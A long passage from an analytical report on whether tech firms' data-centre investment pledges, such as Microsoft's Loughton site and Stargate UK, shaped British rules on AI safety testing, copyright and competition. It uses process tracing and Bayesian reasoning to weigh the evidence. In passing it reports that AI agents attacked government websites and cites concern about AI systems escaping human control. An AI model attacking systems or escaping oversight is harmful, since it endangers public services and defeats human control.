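| Microsoft, UK | September 2025 | $30bn, half of it capital spending | Acton and Newport nearly complete in June 2026 | Grid power at Loughton |
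| Google, UK | September 2025 | £5bn | Waltham Cross opened in September 2025 | None reported there |
| CoreWeave, UK | September 2025 | £1.5bn | Lanarkshire named an AI Growth Zone in January 2026 | None reported |
| Stargate, US | January 2025 | $500bn | Part of Abilene running in September 2025; an expansion there dropped by March 2026 | Financing and changing needs at Abilene; local opposition in Michigan |
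| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | 1 GW of capacity, no sum | First 200 MW due in 2026; some chip exports authorised in November 2025 | Depends on US export licences |

Power is the best-documented cause. At Loughton, Nscale blames a "London-wide grid issue", which suits a company about to sell shares because it puts the fault elsewhere. Microsoft hasn't publicly confirmed that power was its reason. But reports of the grid delay appeared three months before Microsoft left, and the two companies kept their other contracts, so a quarrel between them or a general loss of interest is less likely.

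Local opposition was probably not decisive. In its planning minutes of 20 July, Loughton Town Council (2026) noted a petition of more than 2,000 signatures and support for the campaign from the local MP, Neil Hudson. The town council had also asked for a fresh planning application because Nscale had changed its plans, and wanted evidence that the data centre wouldn't strain the grid or raise household bills. But the district council makes the planning decisions, and it had already given outline permission. Although residents might have delayed the project later, no objection had stopped it by the time Microsoft left.

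AI regulation explains little of what happened there. Safety, copyright and competition rules apply across the whole country, so a company leaving because of them would have reason to reconsider all its British sites, but Microsoft gave up only one. Nscale and Microsoft also went ahead in Portugal, where the European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules than Britain's. Britain's competition regulator did propose tougher oversight of Microsoft around the time the company withdrew, but the trouble with the power supply was public by July, well before that proposal.

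If a site can't get electricity until the 2030s, a broader copyright exception or a shelved safety bill won't get it connected sooner, so p1 equals p0 in the decision model. A government that wanted Loughton built could have offered more useful things, such as an earlier grid connection or help with on-site power. Microsoft's 2025 announcement credited British work on planning and electricity supply as well as a "more stable and open regulatory environment".

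The companies behind Stargate UAE can't fill the campus with advanced chips unless the US government permits it, and the Emirates can't relax that rule. A record of whether pledges were delivered therefore has to identify both what stopped a project and which government could have removed the obstacle.

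## How to test whether a pledge changed a rule

Site records can show why a project stalled, but not whether a government softened a rule to get it. To find that out, a reader has to establish what the host had said it would do, date every step it then took, score the change, and only then ask what caused it. Political scientists call this *process tracing*, the close study of evidence from a single case to choose between explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, bases the method on description, because nobody can explain a change without "good snapshots at a series of specific moments".

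### Fixing the starting point

The test starts with the position the host stated before investment talks began. A position stated during the talks is less reliable, even if it predates the announcement, because the host may already have softened the rule while negotiating. A bill, a manifesto or a formal reply to a consultation is good evidence of the earlier position. A remark in an interview is weaker, because ministers often suggest ideas they never adopt.

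A reader may have to look for the government's starting position long before a pledge is announced. In September 2024 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that it would spend £8bn on British data centres over five years. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had met Amazon on 9 July with data centre investments on the agenda, according to *Response* (2024), a disclosure by his department, DSIT. Labour had been in office for four days, so a reader would have to take its starting position from the party's manifesto. Even the manifesto may be too late, because Kyle had visited Amazon's headquarters in Seattle earlier that year, while in opposition, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation into technology companies' influence on Labour.

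The next step is to list every stage the rule went through, such as consultation, draft, vote, start date, guidance and first enforcement, with the date and official text of each. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixing the list of sources and a cutoff date before scoring. Otherwise a scorer who dislikes a result can keep looking for a document that changes it.

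### Scoring the change

Five scores are enough for most cases. In the examples below, a host government has promised to pass a law by the end of the year requiring developers to test large AI models before releasing them.

| Score | What the host does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Adopts more than it had planned | The law also makes developers publish the test results |
| Unchanged | Does what it said, when it said | The law passes in December |
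| Delayed | Keeps the plan but moves the date | Ministers put the bill off until the following year |
| Softer | Weakens the duty, adds exemptions or enforces less | The law covers only models that public bodies use |
| Dropped | Abandons or repeals the rule | Ministers withdraw the bill |

The scorer compares the outcome with the host's stated position, not with existing law. If a government promises a bill and never introduces it, the law hasn't changed, but the scorer marks the rule as "dropped". Some delays never end, so the scorer should decide beforehand when a delay counts as dropped, for example after two years without a bill.

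Prabhakar and colleagues grade whole national policies on a different five-point scale and take two useful precautions. They use a separate mark, "not scorable", when the sources don't provide enough evidence for a score. For example, if a regulator doesn't publish its enforcement decisions, failing to find any isn't evidence that it stopped enforcing. They also judge a rule's legal force separately from its detail, because a voluntary code can be more detailed than a law without being binding.

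The score for British cloud computing depends on both the starting point used for comparison and the legal force of the outcome. On 31 July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, published the final decision of its *Cloud services market investigation*. It recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have strategic market status. On 31 March 2026 the CMA stepped back from doing so, according to the law firm Steptoe, and accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to lower the fees for moving data out of their clouds and make switching easier. Customers may therefore get better terms than they had in 2025, so the outcome might look stricter than the old situation. Compared with the recommendation, it scores "softer", because voluntary commitments replaced the prospect of binding rules.

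### Five tests

Once the score is "delayed", "softer" or "dropped", the question is whether the pledge had anything to do with it. Five tests help:

1. Did the host soften the rule after it began to discuss the investment?
2. Did the firm that made the pledge gain more than firms that made none?
3. Did similar hosts without pledges keep their rules?
4. Do documents or witnesses connect the investment with the rule?
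5. Did the host tighten the rule again once the pledge had failed?

Collier explains that tests differ in how much a pass or a failure proves. A "hoop test" can eliminate an explanation but can't confirm it. Passing a "smoking-gun test" strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. A "straw in the wind" test gives only weak evidence for or against an explanation. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but single tests of that kind are rare in social science.

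### Order in time

The order of events is a hoop test, which can rule out an explanation but can't confirm it. If a host softened a rule before anyone had discussed an investment, the later pledge didn't buy the change. If the discussion came first, that is much weaker evidence that the pledge did buy it, because firms make pledges so often. In June 2025 alone, Amazon announced $20bn for Pennsylvania, $10bn for North Carolina, $13.3bn for Australia and $54bn for Britain, according to Fortune (2025).

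If pledges to a host arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that at least one falls within a period of t years is

1 − e^(−r × t)

With six pledges a year and a period of 90 days, r × t is 6 × 90/365, or 1.48, and the chance is about 77%. Even if pledges had no influence, more than three-quarters of rule changes, including those that made rules stricter, would follow a pledge within 90 days. With two pledges a year, the chance is still about 39%. Also counting pledges made in the 90 days after a change, on the theory that the firm was rewarding the host, doubles the period and raises the chance to about 95% with six pledges a year.

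Firms tend to announce pledges together at summits and state visits, so six pledges a year made on two occasions leave as much of the year without a recent pledge as two pledges would. But governments also like to announce policies on such occasions, which makes a coincidence more likely again. Instead of guessing, a reader can list the host's actual pledges over the past two years and count how many days had one in the preceding 90. If 80% of days did, a pledge shortly before a particular decision is very weak evidence that it influenced the decision.

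### Comparing firms, hosts and what happened afterwards

Comparing firms works best when a decision concerns one company, such as a merger approval or a licence to export the H20 chip that Nvidia designed for China. If a company that promised billions gets its merger approved and a rival with a similar merger but no pledge doesn't, the pledge becomes a plausible reason. The comparison is much less useful for a rule that covers the whole industry. Rivals can benefit from a favour that one firm's pledge secured, so equal gains don't rule out an exchange. The details of such a rule may still favour one company, for example if it exempts firms up to a size just above that company's.

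Suppose six out of ten governments with large pledges softened their AI safety rules within a year, and five out of ten similar governments without pledges did the same. The pledges would then explain roughly one of the six cases. The second group is hard to find because the largest firms make pledges to so many rich countries. Hosts without pledges may also soften rules in the hope of getting one, which would make the effect of investment look smaller than it is. If there are too few hosts without pledges, a researcher could compare hosts whose pledges are large for their economies with hosts whose pledges are small. They could also compare rules within one country. If a government relaxes AI rules, banking rules and building rules in the same month, a pledged data centre is a poor explanation for all three.

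The last comparison is between the rule before and after a pledge fails. A host that softened a rule to get a site has less reason to keep it soft when the firm cancels. If ministers restore the rule and give the cancellation as their reason, that is nearly conclusive evidence that the pledge changed the rule. A rule that stays soft proves little, since ministers may have other reasons not to restore it. Few cases allow this test. Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton, for instance, is too recent and affects only one site.

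### Documents and witnesses

Records of meetings are the best place to look for a link. Kyle's department released the agenda for a meeting with AWS on 3 September 2024, shortly before the £8bn announcement. It listed an "Autumn 2024 announcement" and future data centre investments. Officials had also prepared to discuss several policy issues if Amazon raised them, including the CMA's investigations, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act and legislation on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, also took part. The IET, a professional body for engineers, reports that she said she had met the company the week before the announcement to secure the investment. Democracy for Sale, citing the official summary, reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, asked the two ministers for their views on the CMA.

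Ministers and the company therefore discussed an investment and a regulator in the same call. This gave them an opportunity for an exchange, but it is only straw-in-the-wind evidence that one took place. Officials prepare ministers for whatever a visitor may bring up, so the agenda could have looked the same without any offer. Smoking-gun evidence would be a note in which a minister asks officials to change a bill because of the data centres.

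Such a note might exist but never become public. The department withheld other records, arguing that companies would otherwise be less willing to explain where they "may require additional government support", which is what a reader would want to know. The UK's information regulator rejected complaints about this refusal and a similar one by the Treasury, in ICO (2025) and ICO (2026). Missing documents are therefore weak evidence that no exchange took place. Readers can run the same test in other countries with freedom of information laws. The Australian Treasury, for example, has released documents that its head received about OpenAI.

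### How far one witness should move belief

If an unnamed official tells a newspaper that ministers shelved a bill to keep a data centre, a reader can estimate how likely such an exchange is with Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability from new evidence. The formula needs the probability of an exchange before the report, called the prior, the probability of such a report if there was an exchange, and the probability of one if there wasn't.

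Say the prior is 30%, and such a report would appear in 30% of cases with an exchange and 10% of cases without one. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 56%

The report makes an exchange slightly more likely than not. What matters is that the report is three times likelier with an exchange than without, and 60% against 20% would give the same answer. The result also depends heavily on the prior:

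| Prior | After a report three times likelier under an exchange | After a report ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% |

The larger figure comes from Chile, where in 2005 the right-wing opposition let President Ricardo Lagos abolish a tax break for wealthy shareholders that it had long defended. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) weighed the explanation that Lagos had pressured the opposition into this by publicly challenging it over inequality during an election campaign. Lagos and a finance ministry official both told Fairfield that this was what happened. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony ten times more likely if the explanation was true, even though a government has reason to take credit for a victory. They thought highly of these witnesses after long fieldwork, and a newspaper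 reader knows far less about an unnamed official.

Fairfield and Charman counted the two statements as one piece of evidence, because a president and his officials discuss events and tend to give the same account of them. A second report on the shelved bill would raise the probability from 56% to about 79% if it came from someone with separate knowledge, but would leave it at 56% if the second newspaper had spoken to the same official.

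A denial is weak evidence, because ministers would probably issue one whether or not they had traded a rule for a pledge. If 95% of governments that made such an exchange would deny it, and 99% of those that didn't would also deny it, a denial lowers the probability of an exchange from 30% to 29%. A failed search for documents also tends to lower the probability only slightly. In an example from Bennett (2014), *Process Tracing with Bayes*, finding smoking-gun evidence raises a probability from 40% to 73%, but failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%.

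The same calculation can include timing. Say a pledge always precedes an exchange by 90 days or less, and 77% of other rule changes also follow a pledge that closely. A pledge in that window is then only 1.3 times as likely with an exchange as without one, so finding one raises a 30% prior probability of an exchange to about 36%.

These inputs are judgements, and Fairfield and Charman call one of theirs somewhat arbitrary. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a defence of the method, responds to doubts that its benefits justify the trouble. For AI pledges, the main benefit is that two people who disagree can see whether they differ over the prior or over how they judge the witness.

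### Rival causes

"No exchange" covers several explanations, and the same evidence can count heavily against one and barely against another. In Chile, the opposition had blocked the abolition of the tax break several times since 1990. Fairfield and Charman judged this history a thousand times more likely under their explanation than under the theory that Chile's stable institutions encouraged compromise, because those institutions had not changed. But they judged it only twice as likely as under the theory that wealthy shareholders had less at stake by 2005. A reader therefore has to ask what evidence each rival cause of a softer AI rule would produce.

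| Cause | Who gains | When the rule changes | Which other countries move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange for investment | The firm that made the pledge, or its whole industry | After talks about the investment begin | Mainly hosts with pledges |
| Rivalry with China | Developers of advanced AI | After Chinese advances or security reviews | Mainly countries that develop advanced AI |
| US trade pressure | American firms, with or without pledges | Around tariff deadlines and trade talks | Several of Washington's trading partners at once |
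| Ordinary lobbying | Firms with the most access to officials | After consultations and meetings | Wherever the same firms lobby |
| The government's own growth policy | Firms of all sizes, often in several sectors | After an election, a budget or a published plan | Countries with similar governments |
| Opposition from affected industries | Authors, publishers or smaller rivals | After protests, court cases or consultations | Countries where those industries are strong |

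Rivalry with China is hard to separate from lobbying, because companies cite it when they lobby. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win a race for AI, and quotes OpenAI and Google appealing to that race in their advice on American AI policy. If security is the real motive, a government should relax rules that slow development of advanced models but have little reason to relax merger control.

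Abiri also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, concludes that such advocacy has influenced the European Union's priorities in implementing its AI Act. If American pressure is the cause, we would expect hosts to relax the rules that American officials have criticised, whether or not the affected companies have made any pledges.

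Companies can lobby without investing. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) reports, from official records, that Kyle met Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, every month in the first quarter of 2025. Lobbying may also work without a specific request. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the officials who oversee it, partly because companies know much more about the technology than regulators do. The firms that pledge the most are often among the heaviest lobbyists, so the most useful comparison is with companies that lobby a government but build little in its country.

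Growth policy is the hardest alternative explanation to distinguish from the influence of a pledge. In January 2025 the British government accepted all 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan. If ministers then soften a rule so that hospitals and small businesses adopt AI faster, investment pledges play no part. If they soften it to attract data centres, that is an implicit exchange. Ministers may call both decisions growth policy, so only internal advice about the benefits they expected is likely to show which reason they had.

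Opposition from affected industries usually pushes governments away from leniency, which can hide a pledge's influence. In March 2026 the British government gave up its preferred change to copyright law, an exception that copyright owners would have had to opt out of, and said "we have listened", according to a summary of official correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026). If a pledge pushes a government towards leniency and authors push it back by the same amount, the score is "unchanged" even though the pledge had an effect.

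Several causes can also combine. American pressure might make a minister willing to drop a bill, and a pledge might determine when the minister drops it. Fairfield and Charman assume in their calculation that only one explanation is true, and point out that a combination would have to be listed as a separate explanation.

### Ministers and regulators

A pledge should influence an independent regulator less than it influences ministers, because the regulator has to apply criteria set in law. To affect the regulator through the government, a pledge must influence ministers, and ministers must then influence the regulator. If, for example, the first step has a 50% chance and the second a 30% chance given the first, the chance of both is 15%. A single score for "the government" would hide the difference between the 50% chance for ministers and the 15% chance for the regulator.

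Contact between a minister and a regulator is not enough to establish the second link, because ministers routinely meet regulators. When asked about cloud companies in Parliament, Kyle said he could not comment on the CMA because it was independent (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*). In the call with AWS, he also called the CMA independent but said he had met it. The department's records confirm a meeting on 16 July 2024, a week after his first meeting with Amazon as technology secretary, and DSIT's *Response* (2025) includes the briefing and the official summary. Better evidence would be a request for a particular outcome, or a change to the regulator's leaders, budget or legal duties that followed a company's complaint.

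The cloud decision of March 2026 also shows why it helps to look at firms outside an investment package. Steptoe notes that the CMA had already accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google over their app stores. Google had joined the investment package of September 2025, but Apple was not among its seven companies. The CMA's similar treatment of both firms suggests a general change in how it works more than a favour to AWS or Microsoft. Ministers might still have encouraged that change to please investors.

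### Why suspicious cases mislead

Suspicious cases alone can't show whether pledges change rules, though people usually start with them. If hosts soften a rule after 20 of 100 pledges, and also in 20 of 100 comparable periods without a pledge, then pledges make no difference. But a journalist who collects only the striking cases will have 20 stories of leniency following a pledge and none about the other 180 periods. Prabhakar and colleagues give a similar warning about their own work, since the eight jurisdictions they selected can't show how common anything is worldwide.

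If a case drew attention because a pledge and a lenient rule came close together, counting that timing again as evidence inflates the estimated probability of an exchange. Such cases can still show how an exchange might work. To learn how often exchanges happen, a researcher has to list all pledges above a certain size before looking at any rules, and keep those followed by stricter rules or by no change.

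### The dataset nobody has built

Even a careful set of cases can't measure the average effect of pledges. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from a development research institute, explains that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate its net size. That requires a statistical study in which each row covers one host, one rule and one period, such as a quarter, including the quarters without a pledge. Each row would need:

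- the date, size and legal strength of any pledge, the firm behind it and, if known, the date when talks began;
- the rule's score, given by people who don't know which hosts had received pledges;
- how much of the pledge the firm had built or cancelled;
- the rival causes, such as tariff threats, elections, lobbying meetings and the size of the industries that oppose the firms.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the data needed for this test. It covers 775 data centre projects in 123 countries, with their value, their operators' nationality, and any delays or cancellations. But it leaves out the United States, and its data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the large pledges. It gives only the year of each announcement, while a 90-day test needs the day, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of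 the projects.

Researchers can look for rule changes in the Digital Policy Alert, which tracks policy changes in more than 50 jurisdictions and links each one to an official source. It follows measures through their whole life cycle and covers both competition and intellectual property, according to *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025). The St.Gallen Endowment, which runs the tracker, counts more than 10,000 measures since 2020. Because the tracker relies on official acts, it may miss bills that ministers never introduce.

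Nobody appears to have joined the two sources, which would be laborious and would have to cover many countries. If hosts soften a given rule in 5% of quarters without a pledge and 10% of quarters with one, a study needs about 430 quarters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Tracking three types of rule in five jurisdictions for two years would give only 120 quarters in total. Many of those would not be independent, because the same American tariff threat can affect several hosts at once.

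## The United Kingdom: pledges set against safety, copyright and competition rules

Britain's record is detailed enough to test whether pledges influenced particular decisions, though one country can't show how often pledges change rules. Since 2023, firms have pledged tens of billions of pounds there, while ministers and regulators have loosened some of the rules that matter to those firms and tightened others.

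| Date | Pledges and what became of them | Decisions on rules |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | | Ministers abandon a plan for a broad text and data mining exception |
| April 2023 | | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) blocks Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard |
| October 2023 | | The CMA clears a changed version of the purchase |
| November 2023 | Microsoft pledges £2.5bn | |
| July 2024 | | A new Labour government says it will seek a law on the most powerful AI models |
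| September 2024 | AWS pledges £8bn | |
| December 2024 | | Ministers propose a text and data mining exception with an opt-out |
| January 2025 | Nscale and others pledge £14bn | Ministers replace the CMA's chair |
| February 2025 | | The AI bill slips to the summer at the earliest |
| May 2025 | | Ministers instruct the CMA to support economic growth |
| June 2025 | Amazon pledges $54bn | The AI bill slips by at least another year |
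| July 2025 | OpenAI signs a memorandum with the government | |
| September 2025 | Firms announce the £31bn package and Stargate UK | |
| October 2025 | | The CMA gives Google and Apple strategic market status |
| December 2025 | The United States reportedly suspends the technology deal | The digital services tax stays |
| January 2026 | Ministers announce £8.2bn for Lanarkshire | |
| March 2026 | | Ministers drop their preferred copyright exception; the CMA accepts voluntary commitments on cloud services |
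| April 2026 | OpenAI pauses Stargate UK | |
| May 2026 | | The King's Speech contains no AI bill |
| June 2026 | AMD and Nebius make pledges | |
| October 2026 | Microsoft leaves Loughton | The CMA proposes strategic market status for Microsoft; ministers add an AI clause to a cyber security bill and publish the Data Centre Covenant |
| December 2026 | | The business secretary rejects a law on testing AI models before release |

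Timing alone proves very little. Companies made large pledges on six occasions between September 2024 and June 2026. In the two years after AWS's pledge on 11 September 2024, about 534 of 730 days (73%) fell within 90 days after one of these occasions, so a government decision on a randomly chosen day would probably have come soon after a pledge anyway.

### The promised law on powerful models

On safety, Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026). Thirteen days after the election, in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Peter Kyle had met Amazon eight days before the speech, with data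 centres on the agenda. Apart from the timing, nothing connects the meeting with the wording, and a new government has many reasons to word a promise cautiously.

The bill would have made companies submit large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the government's AI safety institute for testing. The government had expected to introduce it before Christmas 2024, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* reported its postponement on 24 February 2025, and a Labour source said ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI firms. City AM also said ministers were hesitant to discourage investment, particularly from American companies.

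This is the best evidence in the British record that ministers softened an AI rule with investment in mind, because someone inside the governing party connected the two rather than just expressing a general wish for growth. But the sources were anonymous, and the later articles drew on the same reporting, so they don't confirm it independently. The sources also gave a second motive. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* describes the delay as an attempt to please the Trump administration, whose vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised "excessive regulation" at the Paris summit. Nobody named a company or data centre that the bill put at risk. If the sources were right, this was an implicit exchange with investors in general, encouraged by American pressure.

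In June 2025 ministers indicated that the bill would wait at least another year while they prepared a broader one that also covered copyright. Both delays came before OpenAI's July memorandum and the September package, so those pledges can't have caused either delay unless the companies were already negotiating them in private. Older pledges could have contributed to the February delay, since AWS had promised £8bn and the government's AI plan of January 2025 counted £14bn of private commitments.

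The September pledges could still have helped keep the bill off the agenda. The next chance to introduce it was the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which left it out. Ministers offered a Regulating for Growth Bill instead. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes that bill's "sandboxing" powers, which let businesses try out new products, including AI, in controlled settings. No source has linked the omission to a particular pledge, and ministers had been moving away from the omitted bill for more than a year.

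Pressure for a law grew again over the summer, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. AI agents had attacked government websites in several countries, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about AI's dangers. Ministers' statements differed. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026), by then the AI minister, wrote that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Within about two weeks, he had told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 12 October he promised, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to "legislate wherever necessary".

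In a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, said the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, could protect essential services from AI systems that escape human control. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the amendment would restore a good part of what Labour promised in 2024, though through a narrower law.

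The amendment appeared on 19 October, the day newspapers reported Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton. The loss of that investment is a poor explanation for the stricter rule, because Narayan had announced the plan a week earlier, citing the growing risk from AI agents.

By December ministers had decided to seek international agreement first, using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and turn to a dedicated law at home later (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Burnham had told MPs on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching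 the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

Reynolds's main reason was access to AI models, not data centres. Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that he feared Britain would pass a law and, as a result, have "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worried that a new regulator could cause the UK's AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems. That access depends on the companies' goodwill, and Narayan's October statement describes weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" it.

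A developer can therefore press a government without promising to build anything, by leaving it uncertain whether it will keep selling its best models there or showing them to officials. If this pressure, rather than pledges, explains leniency, governments should be lenient on safety testing, where developers control access, but not especially on mergers or copyright, and firms that have pledged nothing should benefit too. Byrne disputes the premise, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His argument is stronger if developers would lose more by leaving a large market than by complying, which neither he nor Reynolds has shown.

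If two years without a bill counts as "dropped", the law promised in July 2024 met that test in July 2026. The cyber clause could raise the score to "softer", depending on the powers Parliament approves, but either way the government did less than it promised. The evidence suggests that hopes of investment influenced the government in February 2025, but by December 2026 ministers were talking mainly about access to models.

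### The copyright exception that ministers gave up

Ministers moved towards developers on copyright and then moved back. British law already lets researchers copy works for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. The previous Conservative government had planned to extend this to commercial use and abandoned the idea in February 2023 after protests from the creative industries. On 17 December 2024 Labour ministers revived it in a weaker form. They asked for views on four options:

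- leaving the law as it was;
- requiring a licence in every case;
- a broad text and data mining exception;
- a broad exception with an opt-out, so that developers could copy any work unless its owner had reserved it, together with duties to be open about training data.

The government preferred the opt-out, but most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation, which closed on 25 February 2025, rejected that option, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The responses do not measure public opinion, and officials noted that many repeated template letters from campaign groups. Some AI developers also disliked the opt-out, because it would still have been stricter than the rules in competing countries.

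On 18 March 2026 the government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred way forward. This counts as "stricter" than the position ministers took in December 2024, although the law on copying had not changed. Firms had announced the £31bn package six months earlier, and OpenAI had a British project that it said depended on the regulatory climate, so if pledges were buying copyright policy, they should have had an effect by then.

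Officials gave a reason that closely fits the decision model. They were unsure whether reform would "secure significant investment in AI development in the UK", or how much the country would gain from that investment. In the model's terms, they couldn't say that p1, the chance of investment with the concession, was much higher than p0, the chance without it, and they weren't sure of V, the value of that investment. They also expected most training to happen wherever the law was most permissive. A British exception with an opt-out would not have been the most permissive, so ministers would have suffered the political damage of a concession and probably still have lost the training work to America.

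Ministers faced strong political opposition to the copyright exception. Elton John and Dua Lipa led a public campaign against it, and the Lords had fought over copyright while debating a separate data bill. This fits Culpepper's account of noisy politics, and nobody had put ministers under as much pressure over the testing of AI models.

The decision doesn't rule out that the pledges had some influence, because authors didn't get what they wanted either. Most respondents asked for a law that would make developers disclose their training data. The government instead proposed to monitor such laws abroad and draw up "best practice" with the industry. It also decided not to intervene in the market for licences. The pledges may have helped to stop ministers from tightening the rules, but officials' doubts about the evidence explain the lack of tighter rules equally well.

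American developers also had less at stake than the public debate suggested, because they can train their models abroad and still sell them in Britain. Breese reports that the picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its court case against the AI company Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. A firm that can avoid a rule so easily has little reason to use its political influence to change it.

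At Labour's autumn 2026 conference, Narayan cited the strict copyright law as an argument against an AI bill, saying it was illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law, according to Breese. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission risks a civil lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban. Narayan's argument also doesn't apply to models trained abroad and sold in Britain, which Labour's manifesto promise was mostly about.

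### Stargate UK

OpenAI's British project is the clearest case of a firm naming regulation as a reason for not building. It began in July 2025, when the company signed a memorandum of understanding with the government. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, OpenAI was careful to call its commitments non-binding. They included exploring the use of AI in public services, helping develop AI capacity under British control and working on security research. OpenAI also said it would add to its British staff of about 100. The memorandum gave the company a possible route to government customers, which may have been worth more to it than any change in the rules.

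In September 2025, during the state visit, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, a set of sites that would run OpenAI's technology in Britain. Nscale wrote that OpenAI would "explore offtake of up to 8,000" Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number could grow to 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying what a project produces, in this case computing time. This wording did not commit OpenAI to buy anything, since the company promised only to explore a purchase, "up to 8,000" includes zero, and 31,000 was only a possibility.

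The only site that Nscale named was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, which already has about 35 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity. Computer Weekly found no planning applications or construction there for the expansion. The missing applications are strong evidence that nobody had started on the expansion, but weak evidence about the first stage. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the figure used above for Stargate UAE, the first 8,000 chips need 16 MW and might have fitted into existing buildings if there was enough free space. The full 31,000 would have needed 62 MW, more than the whole site has. OpenAI also seems not to have inspected a key site before the announcement, according to Guardian reporting summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

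OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, nine days after the end of the quarter in which the first chips were due. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The pause did not reduce the government's £31bn total, because OpenAI was not among the seven companies whose pledges made up that figure. At Loughton's price of about £87,000 per chip, the first stage would cost about £700m and the full version £2.7bn.

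The complaint about energy is credible. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Finland, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web. If a firm pays 6p a kilowatt-hour in America and 24p in Britain, running the first stage's 16 MW all year, which takes about 140 million kilowatt-hours, would cost about £25m more in Britain. If the £700m is spread evenly over five years, the extra electricity cost would add about 18% to each year's £140m. This is a serious handicap, but OpenAI knew British electricity prices when it made the announcement.

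The complaint about regulation is weaker. OpenAI named copyright in particular, and the government had given up its preferred copyright exception three weeks earlier. But Nscale had described Stargate UK as a place to deploy OpenAI's technology, so the exception would matter only if OpenAI also meant to train models there. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable", since other European countries have similar copyright problems and stricter AI rules. He suspected the real reasons were energy costs and an overstretched global investment plan.

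Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of the government's information technology, considered the official reasons for the pause real but incomplete. He pointed to OpenAI's plans to go public, which gave it a reason to reduce risky commitments. Bloomberg Law also connected the pause with OpenAI "reining in" its spending before the listing. This explanation fits OpenAI's decision weeks earlier to drop its expansion at Abilene, Texas, where power was cheap and British copyright was not an issue.

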